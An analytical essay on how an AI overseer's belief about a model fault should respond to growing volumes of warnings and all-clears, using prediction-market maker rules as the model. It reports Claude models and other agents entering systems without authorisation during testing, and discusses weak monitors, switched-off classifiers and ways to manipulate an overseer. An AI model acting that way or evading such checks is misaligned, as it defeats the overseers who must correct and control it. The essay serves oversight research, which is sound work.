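# Should new evidence move an AI overseer's beliefs less as the volume of evidence grows?

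## What an AI overseer believes and what moves its beliefs

An AI overseer is any person, team or program that estimates whether an AI system is safe and revises that estimate as evidence arrives. The estimate may be a number, a colour on a dashboard or a phrase in a public document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses phrases. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, put the risk of sabotage by its models at "very low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), in August the company raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An overseer has to decide how far such incidents should move its estimate, and whether that depends on how much evidence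 it already has.

### Signals, odds and log-odds

The overseer's belief is the probability p that some fault exists. A signal is one item that bears on this belief, such as a user's complaint, a monitor's alarm, or a test result. Signals that point to danger are called warnings, and those that point to safety are called all-clears.

The standard measure of a signal's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the signal if the fault exists divided by the chance of seeing it if the fault does not. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information about the fault. To update, the overseer turns its probability into odds, p/(1−p), and multiplies by the likelihood ratio. Most practitioners first take the natural logarithm of the odds, which gives the log-odds and turns the multiplication into addition.

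Suppose an overseer gives a 10% chance that a coding assistant has a certain fault. The odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are about −2.20. The overseer then receives a warning that is twice as likely if the fault exists as if it does not. The logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the log-odds rise to −1.50, the odds become 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 18%. A second warning of the same strength, independent of the first, raises the probability to 31%. An all-clear that is half as likely if the fault exists as if it does not lowers the log-odds by 0.69 and returns the probability to 18%.

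Responsiveness is how far one more signal moves the belief, and it makes most sense to measure it in log-odds. The warning that raised the belief from 10% to 18% would raise it from 50% to 67%, but from 99% only to 99.5%. An overseer close to certainty therefore moves little in percentage terms even when every signal still adds the same 0.69 to its log-odds, and its responsiveness has fallen only if that amount has shrunk.

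The addition is valid only when the signals are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the fault exists, seeing one report doesn't change the probability of another. Real reports often don't meet this condition.

An overseer also rarely knows the likelihood ratio. One of the few published figures that approximates a likelihood ratio comes from OpenAI. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search past conversations for users whose mood worsens. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. This figure is a relative risk, because it compares breach rates between two groups of conversations, but the likelihood ratio is also close to 2 if breaches and worsening moods are both uncommon. A user's worsening mood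 is evidence about one conversation, though, so an overseer who wants to know whether the model as a whole is safe can't simply add 0.69 (the natural log of 2) for every annoyed user.

More often, only half of the likelihood ratio is reported. Anthropic runs a supervising model over the work of Claude Code, its coding tool, to catch misaligned actions. Anthropic reports that in a pilot test the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attack scenarios. That catch rate is the numerator of the ratio. The denominator is the rate at which the supervisor flags harmless work, but the pilot results give only catch rates. If the supervisor flags one harmless action in a hundred, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 91 and is strong evidence of misalignment, but the ratio falls below 2 if it flags one in two.

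All-clears need the same scrutiny, because a monitor's silence is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have raised an alarm if something were wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's bioweapon classifiers, programs meant to block dangerous help, did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A classifier that is switched off stays quiet whether or not anything is wrong, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An overseer who counted each quiet week as an all-clear would have grown more confident without gaining any evidence.

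### What reaches overseers today

The large AI companies already combine several kinds of signal, in very different quantities. Anthropic says its staff report odd behaviour through a thumbs-down button and internal Slack channels, and outside users report it through a similar button, by email or on social media. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model also checks at least a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands. It produces around 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common false alarms, a tool summarises the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 positives. As of February, neither the supervising model nor the staff had found an action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage the company worries about, so nearly every positive was very weak evidence of serious sabotage.

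The number of reports also depends on how hard people look for problems. Anthropic notes that its staff are especially inclined to report issues in the first few days with a new model. A burst of reports after a launch may therefore reflect a worse model or just closer scrutiny from users.

Anthropic relied on far fewer signals when it judged whether its models could automate research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the models had outgrown most of the relevant tests, and that Anthropic based its conclusion about this catastrophic risk primarily on a survey of 16 staff members. By contrast, 10,000 positives a week left its sabotage estimate at "very low". There is nothing wrong with this difference in principle, but it means that a raw count of signals is a poor guide to how much evidence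 there is.

OpenAI's sources overlap with these. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gives staff a route for raising AI safety concerns, which it treats separately from misconduct. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session. The company also used failures it had observed to build new adversarial tests. That is sensible engineering, but a single fault can then appear as a complaint, an alarm and a failed test, and a careless overseer would count it as three signals. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

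Some warnings come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during evaluations. Five days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Four incidents are few next to 10,000 positives a week, but the company cited cybersecurity incidents when it changed its estimate.

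### Price as belief

The most developed work on how responsiveness should depend on volume, meaning the total number of signals whichever way they point, is about prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely, and who is indifferent to risk, values the contract at 60 cents, so the market price reflects what traders believe. In a small market, a willing buyer may find no seller. A market maker is a program that solves this problem by always offering to buy and sell, and it changes its price after each trade.

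The price corresponds to the overseer's belief. Buying "the fault exists" corresponds to a warning, and buying "it does not" corresponds to an all-clear. Liquidity is how much trade it takes to move the price, so it is the inverse of responsiveness. A highly liquid market maker behaves like an overseer whose belief takes a great many reports to move.

Market designers have had to choose that liquidity explicitly. Li and Vaughan's 2013 paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, points out an odd feature of the best-known designs. In a market on a US presidential election, these older market makers quote the same price after traders have bought 100 Democratic contracts and no Republican ones as after they have bought 10,100 Democratic and 10,000 Republican ones. The next trade also shifts the price by the same amount in both cases, because the price depends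 only on the difference between the two totals. An updating rule like this, with responsiveness set in advance whatever the volume, is a fixed rule. In 2010 Othman and colleagues proposed a volume-adaptive rule, in which each trade moves the price less as trading volume grows.

The case for adapting is practical. Li and Vaughan explain that if the price reacts too quickly, it will jump about once there are many traders. If it reacts too slowly, traders may not have the money to push it to where they collectively think it belongs. The designer has to pick a setting before knowing how many traders will come, which practitioners regard as "a black art". Aldridge (2026) notes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that, in the standard design, a more liquid market maker also exposes its operator to a larger maximum loss. Aldridge also observes that the prediction markets with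 real volume now mostly do without market makers and let traders quote prices to one another. An overseer can't do the same, because it has to hold some estimate at every moment, including when hardly anyone is reporting, and market makers were invented for that situation.

### Where the comparison strains

Traders have to stake money to move the price, and they lose their stake if the event shows they moved it the wrong way. A user who clicks a thumbs-down button risks nothing by being wrong. How much this difference matters depends partly on how hard a signal is to fake, which varies a great deal between sources.

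A subtler and probably more important difference is that traders take the current price into account. In the standard design, a risk-neutral trader has a reason to trade only if the price differs from their own belief. The thousandth trade is therefore evidence that someone saw a price that already reflected 999 trades and still thought it was wrong. People who file complaints, by contrast, usually don't know what the overseer already believes. They complain because they saw something go wrong, so the thousandth complaint may mean only that one more person ran into the same problem.

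A trader's decision not to trade also becomes harder to interpret once liquidity adapts. Li and Vaughan show that a market with adaptive liquidity has to give up the guarantee that a trader with enough money can always push the price to match their belief. Traders whose beliefs fall within a certain range gain nothing by trading, and the width of that range measures how much information the market loses. The market's designer can calculate that loss, but an AI overseer has no formula for what proportion of silent users noticed nothing, didn't know where to report, or couldn't be bothered.

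A bet on an election settles on a known date. Some safety questions can also be settled, such as whether an agent entered another company's servers. Others may never be, such as whether a model has a subtle tendency to cut corners when unwatched. Anthropic concedes that its follow-up investigations could miss subtler kinds of misalignment that leave no blatant proof. If a question is never settled, nobody collects winnings, and the overseer gets little chance to learn which of its sources were right.

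Finally, some of the reasons for making a price less responsive are unrelated to interpreting evidence well. Liquidity affects the market operator's risk, and adaptive designs can earn the operator a profit, but an overseer has no such stake. The case for making an overseer harder to move as signals accumulate is therefore an argument by analogy. It has to hold in cases that market models mostly leave out, such as when reports repeat one another, systems change between reports, or senders can create unlimited accounts.

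### Sixty and forty

For example, an overseer may need to judge whether a deployed coding assistant has a fault that makes it delete files outside the folder it was told to work in. At first, the overseer has received 60 warnings and 40 all-clears. Some months later, the totals are 6,000 and 4,000. The disagreement is over whether the overseer should then be more confident in its answer.

Warnings make up 60% of the signals on both occasions, but their lead over the all-clears has grown from 20 to 2,000. An overseer who judges by the lead now has far more reason to believe there is a fault, while one who judges by the share has learned nothing new since the first hundred signals. The election example instead holds the lead at 100 while the volume grows.

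If 100 more warnings arrived at the early stage, they would raise the share of warnings from 60% to 80%. At the later stage, they would raise it from 60% to about 60.4%. The lead would grow by 100 either way. An overseer that goes by the share would therefore change its belief a lot at the early stage and hardly at all at the later one, while an overseer that goes by the lead would change its belief by the same amount at both. The totals don't show whether the 100 warnings came from a hundred people or from one, or whether the developer shipped a new version of the assistant the day before.

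One way the overseer can go wrong is by missing a real warning. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes recent cases in which AI agents broke out of testing environments and into other companies' systems. Several jurisdictions already have reporting rules, but the public learned of such incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached firms and government evaluators. Inside a company, people can become less attentive when they have many things to check. Claude Code usually asks users to approve commands that are not on their approved list. Anthropic finds this check weak against even simply disguised malicious commands, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and people have stopped being careful.

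The other danger is that whoever sends the most messages sets the overseer's estimate, if messages alone can move it. A competitor who wants the assistant withdrawn can send thousands of warnings, and a developer who wants it left alone can send all-clears. A volume-adaptive overseer is harder to manipulate this way, but it gives a patient sender another option. The sender can send warnings and all-clears in equal numbers, which leaves the belief roughly where it was but makes the overseer slower to respond to the next genuine warning.

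## Fixed responsiveness, where every signal counts the same

Under a fixed rule, a sender gains nothing by mixing warnings and all-clears in equal numbers, because each pair cancels out and the next warning moves the belief as far as it would have without them. The best-known rule of this kind is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets.

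### How the market maker sets its price

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) builds on scoring rules, an older way to get an honest forecast from one person. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what then happened. In the logarithmic version, the payment is a constant plus b times the natural log of that probability, where b is a positive number that sets the stakes. Forecasters maximize their expected payment by reporting what they believe. But a scoring rule offers no good way to combine different people's forecasts. Hanson proposed that people share one rule in sequence. Anyone may replace the current forecast and collect the payment for the new one, provided they pay the previous forecaster what the old forecast earned.

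In the notation of *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010), a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p) if that outcome occurs. With b = $10, a trader who raises the market's probability of a fault from 50% to 88% gains about $5.70 if the fault exists and loses about $14.30 if it doesn't.

The same rule can run as a market maker that sells contracts. Let q₁ be the number of contracts that traders hold on "the fault exists" and q₂ the number they hold on "it does not". The market maker uses a cost function,

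C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and with more than two outcomes the bracket simply has one term for each. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price at any moment is the slope of C, or the cost per contract of a very small purchase:

p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)).

The formula for p₂ is the same but with q₂ in the numerator, so the two prices always add up to $1. If b is 10 and nobody has traded, both prices are 50 cents. The first fault contract costs about 51.2 cents, because its price rises from 50 to 52.5 cents during the purchase.

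The parameter b also limits what the market maker can lose. Suppose everyone buys fault contracts and the fault turns out to be real. The market maker has taken in C(q) − C(0) and must pay out $1 on each of the q₁ contracts. When q₁ is very large, C(q) is almost equal to q₁, so the loss approaches C(0), which is b ln 2. With b = 10, that is $6.93, whether traders bought a thousand contracts or a million. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that each forecaster pays off the one before, so the market maker's loss depends only on the starting forecast and the final one.

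### Log-odds and the lead

Dividing p₁ by p₂ removes the shared denominator and leaves e^((q₁−q₂)/b). The log-odds of the market price are therefore

ln(p₁/p₂) = (q₁ − q₂)/b.

Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, note the same relation between log-odds and net contracts. Each fault contract adds 1/b to the log-odds and each opposing contract subtracts 1/b, regardless of earlier contracts.

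A Bayesian overseer does this sum when every signal is independent and equally strong. One contract corresponds to a warning with a likelihood ratio of e^(1/b). With b = 10, the ratio is about 1.105, so a warning is roughly 10% more likely if the fault exists than if it doesn't. A warning that is twice as likely if the fault exists corresponds to a b of about 1.44.

The match also requires all-clears to be exactly as strong as warnings, which often isn't true. If a monitor catches 91% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless work, an alarm raises the log-odds of an attack by 4.5, but silence lowers them by only 2.4. An overseer can handle this by treating a stronger signal as a larger purchase, like one a confident trader would make. With b = 10, an alarm would count as buying about 45 contracts, and silence as buying about 24 on the other side. The rule is still fixed, because the overseer chose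 those weights in advance and they don't depend on the volume of evidence.

Li and Vaughan's election example shows why the total number of contracts doesn't affect the price. With 10,100 Democratic and 10,000 Republican contracts, every term in the price formula contains the factor e^(10,000/b). Dividing it out leaves the price for 100 Democratic contracts and no Republican ones. If b is 100, the Democratic price is 73.1 cents in both markets, and one more Democratic contract raises it to 73.3 cents in both. A pair of contracts, one on each candidate, pays $1 whoever wins, and the market maker sells the pair for $1. Someone who buys the pair takes no view on the election, so the purchase shouldn't move the price.

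However, an overseer that stores only the lead can't distinguish a question nobody has looked at from one that has divided thousands of people. Li and Vaughan point out that if traders can sell contracts as well as buy them, a market maker's records likewise look much the same after very little trade as after heavy trade by people who disagree.

### Sixty and forty under the fixed rule

For the coding assistant that may delete files, 60 warnings and 40 all-clears give the warnings a lead of 20. With b = 10 and a starting belief of 50%, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of a fault is 88%. An overseer who started at 10% would add the same 2 to log-odds of −2.20 and reach 45%.

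At 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, the lead is 2,000 and the log-odds are 200. Under the rule, the chance that there is no fault is then about one in 10^87, and starting at 50% or 10% makes no practical difference. Another 100 warnings add 10 to the log-odds at either stage. Early on, that raises the belief from 88% to 99.9994%, but when the log-odds are already 200, the change in probability is too small to notice on a dashboard.

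The overseer should be suspicious of a figure as extreme as one in 10^87, and the totals give it another reason to be. If warnings and all-clears are equally strong evidence in opposite directions and b is 10, each signal points the right way only 52.5% of the time. A real fault should then produce about 5,250 warnings in 10,000 signals, give or take 50. The 6,000 warnings received are 15 standard deviations above that. Each signal may be stronger than the overseer assumed, in which case near certainty is justified. But many of the warnings may repeat one another, or people who saw nothing wrong may rarely send an all-clear, and then log-odds of 200 are far too high. With 60 warnings in 100 signals, the same mismatch is only 1.5 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

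A market would be unlikely to reach log-odds of 200, because traders, unlike people who file complaints, have a financial reason to stop. If every trader thought a fault was 60% likely, they would push the price only to 60 cents, which takes a lead of about four contracts when b = 10. Further trade might add thousands of contracts to both sides, but anyone who pushed the lead much higher would be paying more than they thought the contracts were worth.

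### Choosing b

The table shows how much depends on b, starting from a belief of 50%.

| b | Belief after one warning | 60 warnings, 40 all-clears | 6,000 warnings, 4,000 all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | over 99.9999% | near certainty |
| 10 | 52.5% | 88% | near certainty |
| 100 | 50.25% | 55% | over 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 50.025% | 50.5% | 88% |

A designer who expects a hundred signals, and wants the overseer to reach 88% belief when 60% of them are warnings, would choose b = 10. A designer who expects ten thousand signals would need b = 1,000 to get the same result. Choosing b has a reputation as a black art because the right value depends on how many signals will arrive.

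With a small b, the price never settles. In *A Bayesian Market Maker* (2012), Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues calculated how widely it swings when traders continue to disagree and trade in typical amounts. For single contracts around a price of 50 cents, their formula puts the gap between the price after a purchase and the price after a sale at 46 cents when b is 1, 5 cents when b is 10, and half a cent when b is 100. The swings don't fade because the thousandth trade counts as much as the first. Away from 50 cents, they are also lopsided. With b = 1 and a consensus of 88%, one purchase takes the price to 95 cents while one sale takes it to 73, so the price at a random moment may be a poor guide to what traders think.

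With a large b, the price hardly responds to a modest number of trades. *Automated market makers and liquidity* (Bayesian Investor, 2013) describes a trader's experience of both high and low liquidity in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project. In the first year, the market maker supplied so much liquidity that traders could make plenty of money by pushing the price from its initial setting towards a fairly obvious consensus, so much of the reward went to information of little value. The next year the organisers cut the liquidity, and the price moved quickly to a crude estimate of what traders believed, but there was too little liquidity later on. This is one trader's account, but it fits the arithmetic.

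### Bias and convergence

*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) made the choice of b more precise by splitting the gap between the truth and the current price into sampling error, market-maker bias and convergence error.

Sampling error is the error that would remain if traders dealt only with one another until nobody wanted to trade further. Each trader's belief is noisy, so even the pooled belief is somewhat wrong. If the noise is independent across traders and centred on the truth, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of traders.

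Market-maker bias is the gap between that pooled belief and the price at which trading stops when everyone trades with the market maker instead. For small b it is about cb, where c depends on the traders' beliefs, their risk aversion and the cost function's form. Chen and Pennock helped explain this bias in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* by proving that Hanson's market maker is equivalent to one with exponential utility, a standard model of risk aversion. In effect, the market has one extra participant, who starts from 50:50 and bets more heavily as b grows.

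For a yes-or-no question where all N traders have the same risk aversion a and their log-odds average L, the equations of Dudík and colleagues put the final market price at log-odds of L/(1 + ab/N). With ten traders, a = 1 and average log-odds of 2 (88%), the price ends at 86% when b is 1 and at 73% when b is 10. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) describes something similar under a different scoring rule, where the market maker supplies the prior, the trader supplies the evidence, and the market maker's weight falls as more traders join.

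Convergence error is the gap between the current price and the price at which trading would stop. It shrinks with the number of trades t as γ^t, where γ = 1 − Θ(b), which means that 1 − γ is proportional to b when b is small. In an example with ten traders and five outcomes, the paper's formula implies that the squared price error falls tenfold about every 115 trades when b is 0.1, and about every 57 when b is 0.2.

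So a larger b gives more bias but faster convergence, even though it makes the price harder to move. In the model, randomly chosen traders come to the market one at a time, and each trades until they have nothing more to gain. When a trader arrives, there is a gap between the price and what they would pay for one more contract. Buying closes this gap by both raising the price and lowering what the trader would pay. The second effect occurs because a risk-averse trader values another contract less the more they hold.

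On a yes-or-no question, the price closes a share 1/(1 + ab) of the gap, measured in log-odds, and the change in the trader's willingness to trade closes the rest. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the price covers 91% of the gap. The trader leaves with few contracts and almost as willing to trade as before, so is ready to push the price again next time. With b = 10, the price covers only 9%, and the trader leaves with little wish to trade further. Trading stops once no one wants to trade at the current price, which takes fewer trades when b is large. In simulations by Dudík and colleagues, the combined bias and convergence error was lower with a larger b in short markets and with a smaller b in long ones.

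This result holds only if traders can buy any amount, keep coming back, have an appetite for risk that doesn't depend on their wealth, and don't revise their private beliefs when they see the price. The freedom to choose an amount matters most. If each visitor can trade only one contract, as in one of the simulations by Brahma and colleagues, moving the price from 50% to 88% takes at least 2b trades, which is 20 when b is 10 and 200 when b is 100. Complaints are much closer to this case, because a user typically files one report and has no holdings to build up. For an overseer, then, a larger b just means a slower response, as most people would expect.

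The assumption that traders ignore the price is doubtful even in markets. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave groups of three AI agents private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question, then let them trade through Hanson's rule. To find the answer, the agents had to infer one another's clues from price movements. The median market gave the correct outcome a probability of 0.91 overall, but only 0.5 on the hardest puzzle. Running the market for three, six or nine rounds made no significant difference, so the problem was probably the agents' reasoning rather than a lack of trading time. In April 2026, more capable models did better on the easier puzzles, but on the hardest they mostly replaced confident mistakes with prices near 0.5. I doubt any choice of b would have helped much, since a market maker can only add up what traders reveal.

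Dudík and colleagues give one argument for raising b in a bigger market. To keep the bias constant, the designer should set b in proportion to the total cash that traders are willing to spend, which grows with the number of traders. But this argument depends on how much people will bet. An overseer with independent signals of known strength would set b to 1 divided by the log of the likelihood ratio, and would have no reason to change it even if ten thousand signals arrived.

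### The case for a fixed rule

A fixed rule is predictable because moving from one belief to another always takes the same number of net warnings, b times the difference in log-odds. With b = 10, going from 10% to 90% takes 44 net warnings, whether on launch day or after a year of heavy reporting. An overseer could publish that number, and outsiders could check that the overseer kept to it. Prices on today's large exchanges aren't predictable in this way. Feil and Nendel explain that traders there can change the prices they offer when news arrives, so the market price can move without any trades.

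Early and late warnings also count the same. Hanson showed that the total price of a set of trades doesn't depend on their order, and the final log-odds don't either. A user who finds a fault in month twelve therefore has as much influence as one who found it in week one. That seems fair if both are describing the same system, but harder to defend if the developer replaced the model in between.

Finally, a fixed rule keeps what Li and Vaughan call expressiveness, which their adaptive markets give up. In an expressive market, enough trade can bring the price to any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, enough new evidence can bring an overseer with a fixed rule to any such probability, however many reports it has already seen. But 44 fake warnings also move its belief as much as 44 real ones.

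Even under a fixed rule, an overseer's belief can become very hard to change. After 60 warnings and 40 all-clears, 100 more all-clears would take the belief from 88% to about 0.03%. After 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, 100 more would only lower the log-odds from 200 to 190, and it would take 2,000 all-clears to bring the belief down to 50%.

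## Volume-adaptive responsiveness, where each signal counts for less as signals accumulate

Log-odds of 200 arise because the fixed rule divides a lead that keeps growing by a b that never changes. One remedy is to let b grow too. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues, in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker* (2010), kept Hanson's cost function but replaced the constant b with

b(q) = α(q₁ + q₂),

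where α is a small positive constant and q₁ + q₂ is the number of contracts sold on both sides together. With α = 0.1, b is 10 after 100 contracts and 1,000 after 10,000, so the operator no longer has to guess in advance how many traders will come.

The rule requires that traders only buy contracts, never sell them. To bet against the fault, a trader buys "the fault does not exist" instead of selling "the fault exists". The total bought of each contract can then only grow, and the sum of the two totals is the volume. An overseer's records usually only grow too, since people rarely withdraw a complaint.

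### From adding to averaging

Prices work a little differently once b can grow, because each purchase now changes b as well as the lead. With 60 fault contracts and 40 on the other side, a fault contract costs 91.7 cents and its opposite costs 15.6 cents. Together they cost $1.07, so the overseer has to normalise the prices before reading either as a probability. A convenient way is to take a midpoint. A trader pays 91.7 cents to bet on the fault, and buying the opposite contract at 15.6 cents is equivalent to selling the fault contract at 84.4 cents. The midpoint is 88%. (Dividing 91.7 by the sum of the two prices would give 85%, and that figure doesn't change with volume either.) All the beliefs below are midpoints, because their log-odds have a simple formula:

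ln(p/(1−p)) = (q₁ − q₂) / (α(q₁ + q₂)).

If a warning counts as +1 and an all-clear as −1, then (q₁ − q₂)/(q₁ + q₂) is the average signal. This rule divides that average by a constant, whereas the fixed rule divides the sum of the signals by a constant. Under this rule, the overseer's belief therefore depends only on the proportion of signals that are warnings.

After 60 warnings and 40 all-clears about the coding assistant that may delete files, the average signal is 0.2, so the log-odds are 2 and the belief is 88%. After 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, the average and the belief are the same. Another 100 warnings raise the log-odds to 6 and the belief to 99.8% at the early stage, but only to 2.08 and 89% at the later stage.

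The rule also gives unequal weight to the two kinds of signal. After 60 warnings and 40 all-clears, one more warning adds about 0.08 to the log-odds, while one more all-clear subtracts about 0.12, because the all-clear is further from the running average. After 6,000 warnings and 4,000 all-clears, both effects are about a hundred times smaller. Under the fixed rule with b = 10, each signal moves the log-odds by 0.1 in both cases.

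So the averaging overseer becomes much harder to move without becoming any more confident. This combination is odd, and whether it makes sense depends on the question. Othman and colleagues defend it with the example of a coin, where the thousandth flip changes our estimate of the chance of heads much less than the first did. If we start with no idea of that chance, a first head moves the estimate from 50% to 67%, while a head on the thousandth flip of a roughly fair coin moves it by about 0.05 percentage points.

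The argument works for estimating a proportion, such as the share of the assistant's sessions that go wrong. If 60% of a random sample went wrong, a larger sample with the same share shouldn't change the estimate. But the overseer in the example wants to know whether a fault exists at all, which is more like working out whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, when we know it must be one or the other. Each head multiplies the odds of 60% by 1.5, whether it is the first or the thousandth. Sixty heads in 100 flips leave odds of more than 3,000 to 1, and 6,000 in 10,000 leave no realistic doubt. An overseer who averaged would stay at 88% throughout and waste nearly all of the evidence. When signals are independent, then, adding is right for the yes-or-no question, and the case for averaging needs a different argument.

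Prices that add up to more than $1 are unavoidable in a market of this kind. Othman and colleagues proved that no pricing rule can keep the sum at $1, charge the same for a purchase however the trader splits it up, and still respond to volume. If a market has two contracts whose prices always add up to $1, a small purchase of fault contracts that raises their price by x must lower the other price by x. If the order of purchases never affects the total cost, buying either contract must have the same effect on the other's price. Buying the same amount of the other contract therefore lowers the fault price by x, which cancels the effect of the first purchase. Buying both contracts equally never changes the price, so the price can't depend on volume.

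This result doesn't apply to an overseer, because an overseer doesn't charge anyone for a signal. With the midpoint, for example, its probabilities for "fault" and "no fault" add up to 100%, the order of the signals doesn't matter, and its responsiveness still falls with volume.

### What α controls

The average signal lies between −1 and 1, so the log-odds stay between −1/α and 1/α. With α = 0.1, the upper limit is 10, a belief of 99.995%. A single warning with no all-clears reaches that limit, and 10,000 unanimous warnings produce the same belief. A larger α lowers the limit. If α were above about 0.34, an overseer whose policy is to withdraw a product when its belief reaches 95% could never do so, even if every user complained.

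Othman and colleagues suggest choosing α according to how much commission the operator wants to take. With two outcomes, a pair of contracts costs at most 1 + 1.386α dollars, reached when the two sides are equal. They put typical commissions at 5% to 20%, which implies an α between 0.036 and 0.144. With α in that range, a 60% share of warnings would produce a belief between 80% and 99.6%.

That range is less of a problem in a market, where traders correct a price that looks wrong to them. An overseer would need some other way to set α, perhaps by checking how often there was a real fault in past cases where 60% of the signals were warnings. Few overseers are likely to have enough settled cases to do this well.

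### The first warning

Before any signal arrives, the formula divides zero by zero. Othman and colleagues exclude the empty state, so the operator has to start the market with some contracts already outstanding. If the starting quantity is negligible, the first warning takes the belief to 99.995%, and an all-clear straight afterwards brings it back to about 50%. The rule has the opposite fault at 10,000 signals, when it hardly reacts to anything.

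Larger starting totals make the rule less sensitive to early signals. With one imaginary contract on each side, the first warning takes the belief to 97%. With 50 on each side, it takes the belief to 52.5%, the same as under the fixed rule with b = 10. Market operators have a reason to start small, because their maximum loss shrinks towards zero with the starting totals, and Othman and colleagues accept large early price swings in exchange for a small subsidy. An overseer pays no subsidy, so it gains nothing from large early swings. They may also do considerable harm, because the first reports on a new model arrive when people are deciding whether to keep it in service.

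Li and Vaughan designed markets that behave like the fixed rule at first and like the averaging rule later. Their cost function is

C(q) = max over p in Y of [p·q − R(p)].

Here p is a pair of prices, Y is the set of pairs that the market maker may quote, and p·q is what all the contracts sold so far would be worth at those prices. R(p) is a penalty that stabilises prices. When traders have bought few contracts, p·q is small and the penalty largely determines the price, as it does in Hanson's market. After heavy trading, the penalty is negligible and the price depends on the shape of Y.

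A simpler formula gives an overseer the same pattern. Let V be the total number of signals, and set b = 10 + 0.1V. The first warning then takes the belief to 52.5%. At 60 and 40 the belief is 73%, lower than under either rule on its own, because the constant and the growing part each contribute 10 to b. At 6,000 and 4,000 the constant hardly matters, and the belief is 88%. (This is the averaging rule with 50 imaginary signals on each side.)

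In a market, the repair limits which beliefs prices can express, for a geometric reason that Li and Vaughan give. When the two prices are plotted on a graph, the pairs that add up to $1 form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). For every belief to stay reachable at any volume, that line has to be an edge of Y. But a fixed purchase can move the price a long way along a straight edge, even after enormous volume. To make responsiveness fall towards zero, the designer has to bend the edge outwards. Prices then add up to more than $1, and the exact beliefs on the line are out of reach.

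The size of the loss depends on how much the edge curves. In one of the paper's examples, the edge is part of a circle of radius r. With r = 1, the two prices can add up to as much as $1.41, so traders whose beliefs span 41 percentage points may all see no reason to trade. With r = 10, the span is at most 3.5 points, but near 50:50 the same purchase moves the price roughly ten times as far.

An overseer that only reads midpoints avoids most of this loss, because a gap between buying and selling prices doesn't stop anyone from complaining. It still faces the ceiling on the log-odds, which can't exceed 10 when b = 10 + 0.1V.

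### Between adding and averaging

Buy-only markets measure volume by the number of contracts sold. *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework* (Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues, 2014) separates volume from the number of contracts held. In a volume-parameterised market, the cost function C(q, v) depends on q, the net number of each contract that traders hold, and on v, a running total of the size of all trades. If a trader buys a contract and sells it again, q returns to its earlier value but v has grown. Traders can therefore sell as well as buy, and the market maker can still tell heavy disagreement from an absence of trade.

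Their main example is the perspective market, which takes a fixed-liquidity market, lets the parameter b grow with volume v, and adds a fee that also grows with v. The growth rates they recommend include log(v + 1) and v^c, with c between 0 and 1. In both cases b grows more slowly than v, so the rule falls between adding and averaging.

The square root (c = 0.5) is a natural case for an overseer because, if the signals are independent, the lead divided by √V is the number of standard deviations by which they depart from an even split. If a 60% share persists, the belief still approaches certainty, but more slowly than under the fixed rule. The table compares the log-odds under four rules, with the belief in brackets, for an overseer that starts at 50%.

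| Warnings and all-clears | b = 10 (adding) | b = √V | b = 10 + 0.1V | b = 0.1V (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.1 (52.5%) | 1 (73%) | 0.1 (52.5%) | 10 (99.995%) |
| 60 and 40 | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 2 (88%) |
| 160 and 40 | 12 (99.9994%) | 8.5 (99.98%) | 4 (98.2%) | 6 (99.8%) |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 200 (near certainty) | 20 (near certainty) | 1.98 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| 6,100 and 4,000 | 210 (near certainty) | 20.9 (near certainty) | 2.06 (89%) | 2.08 (89%) |

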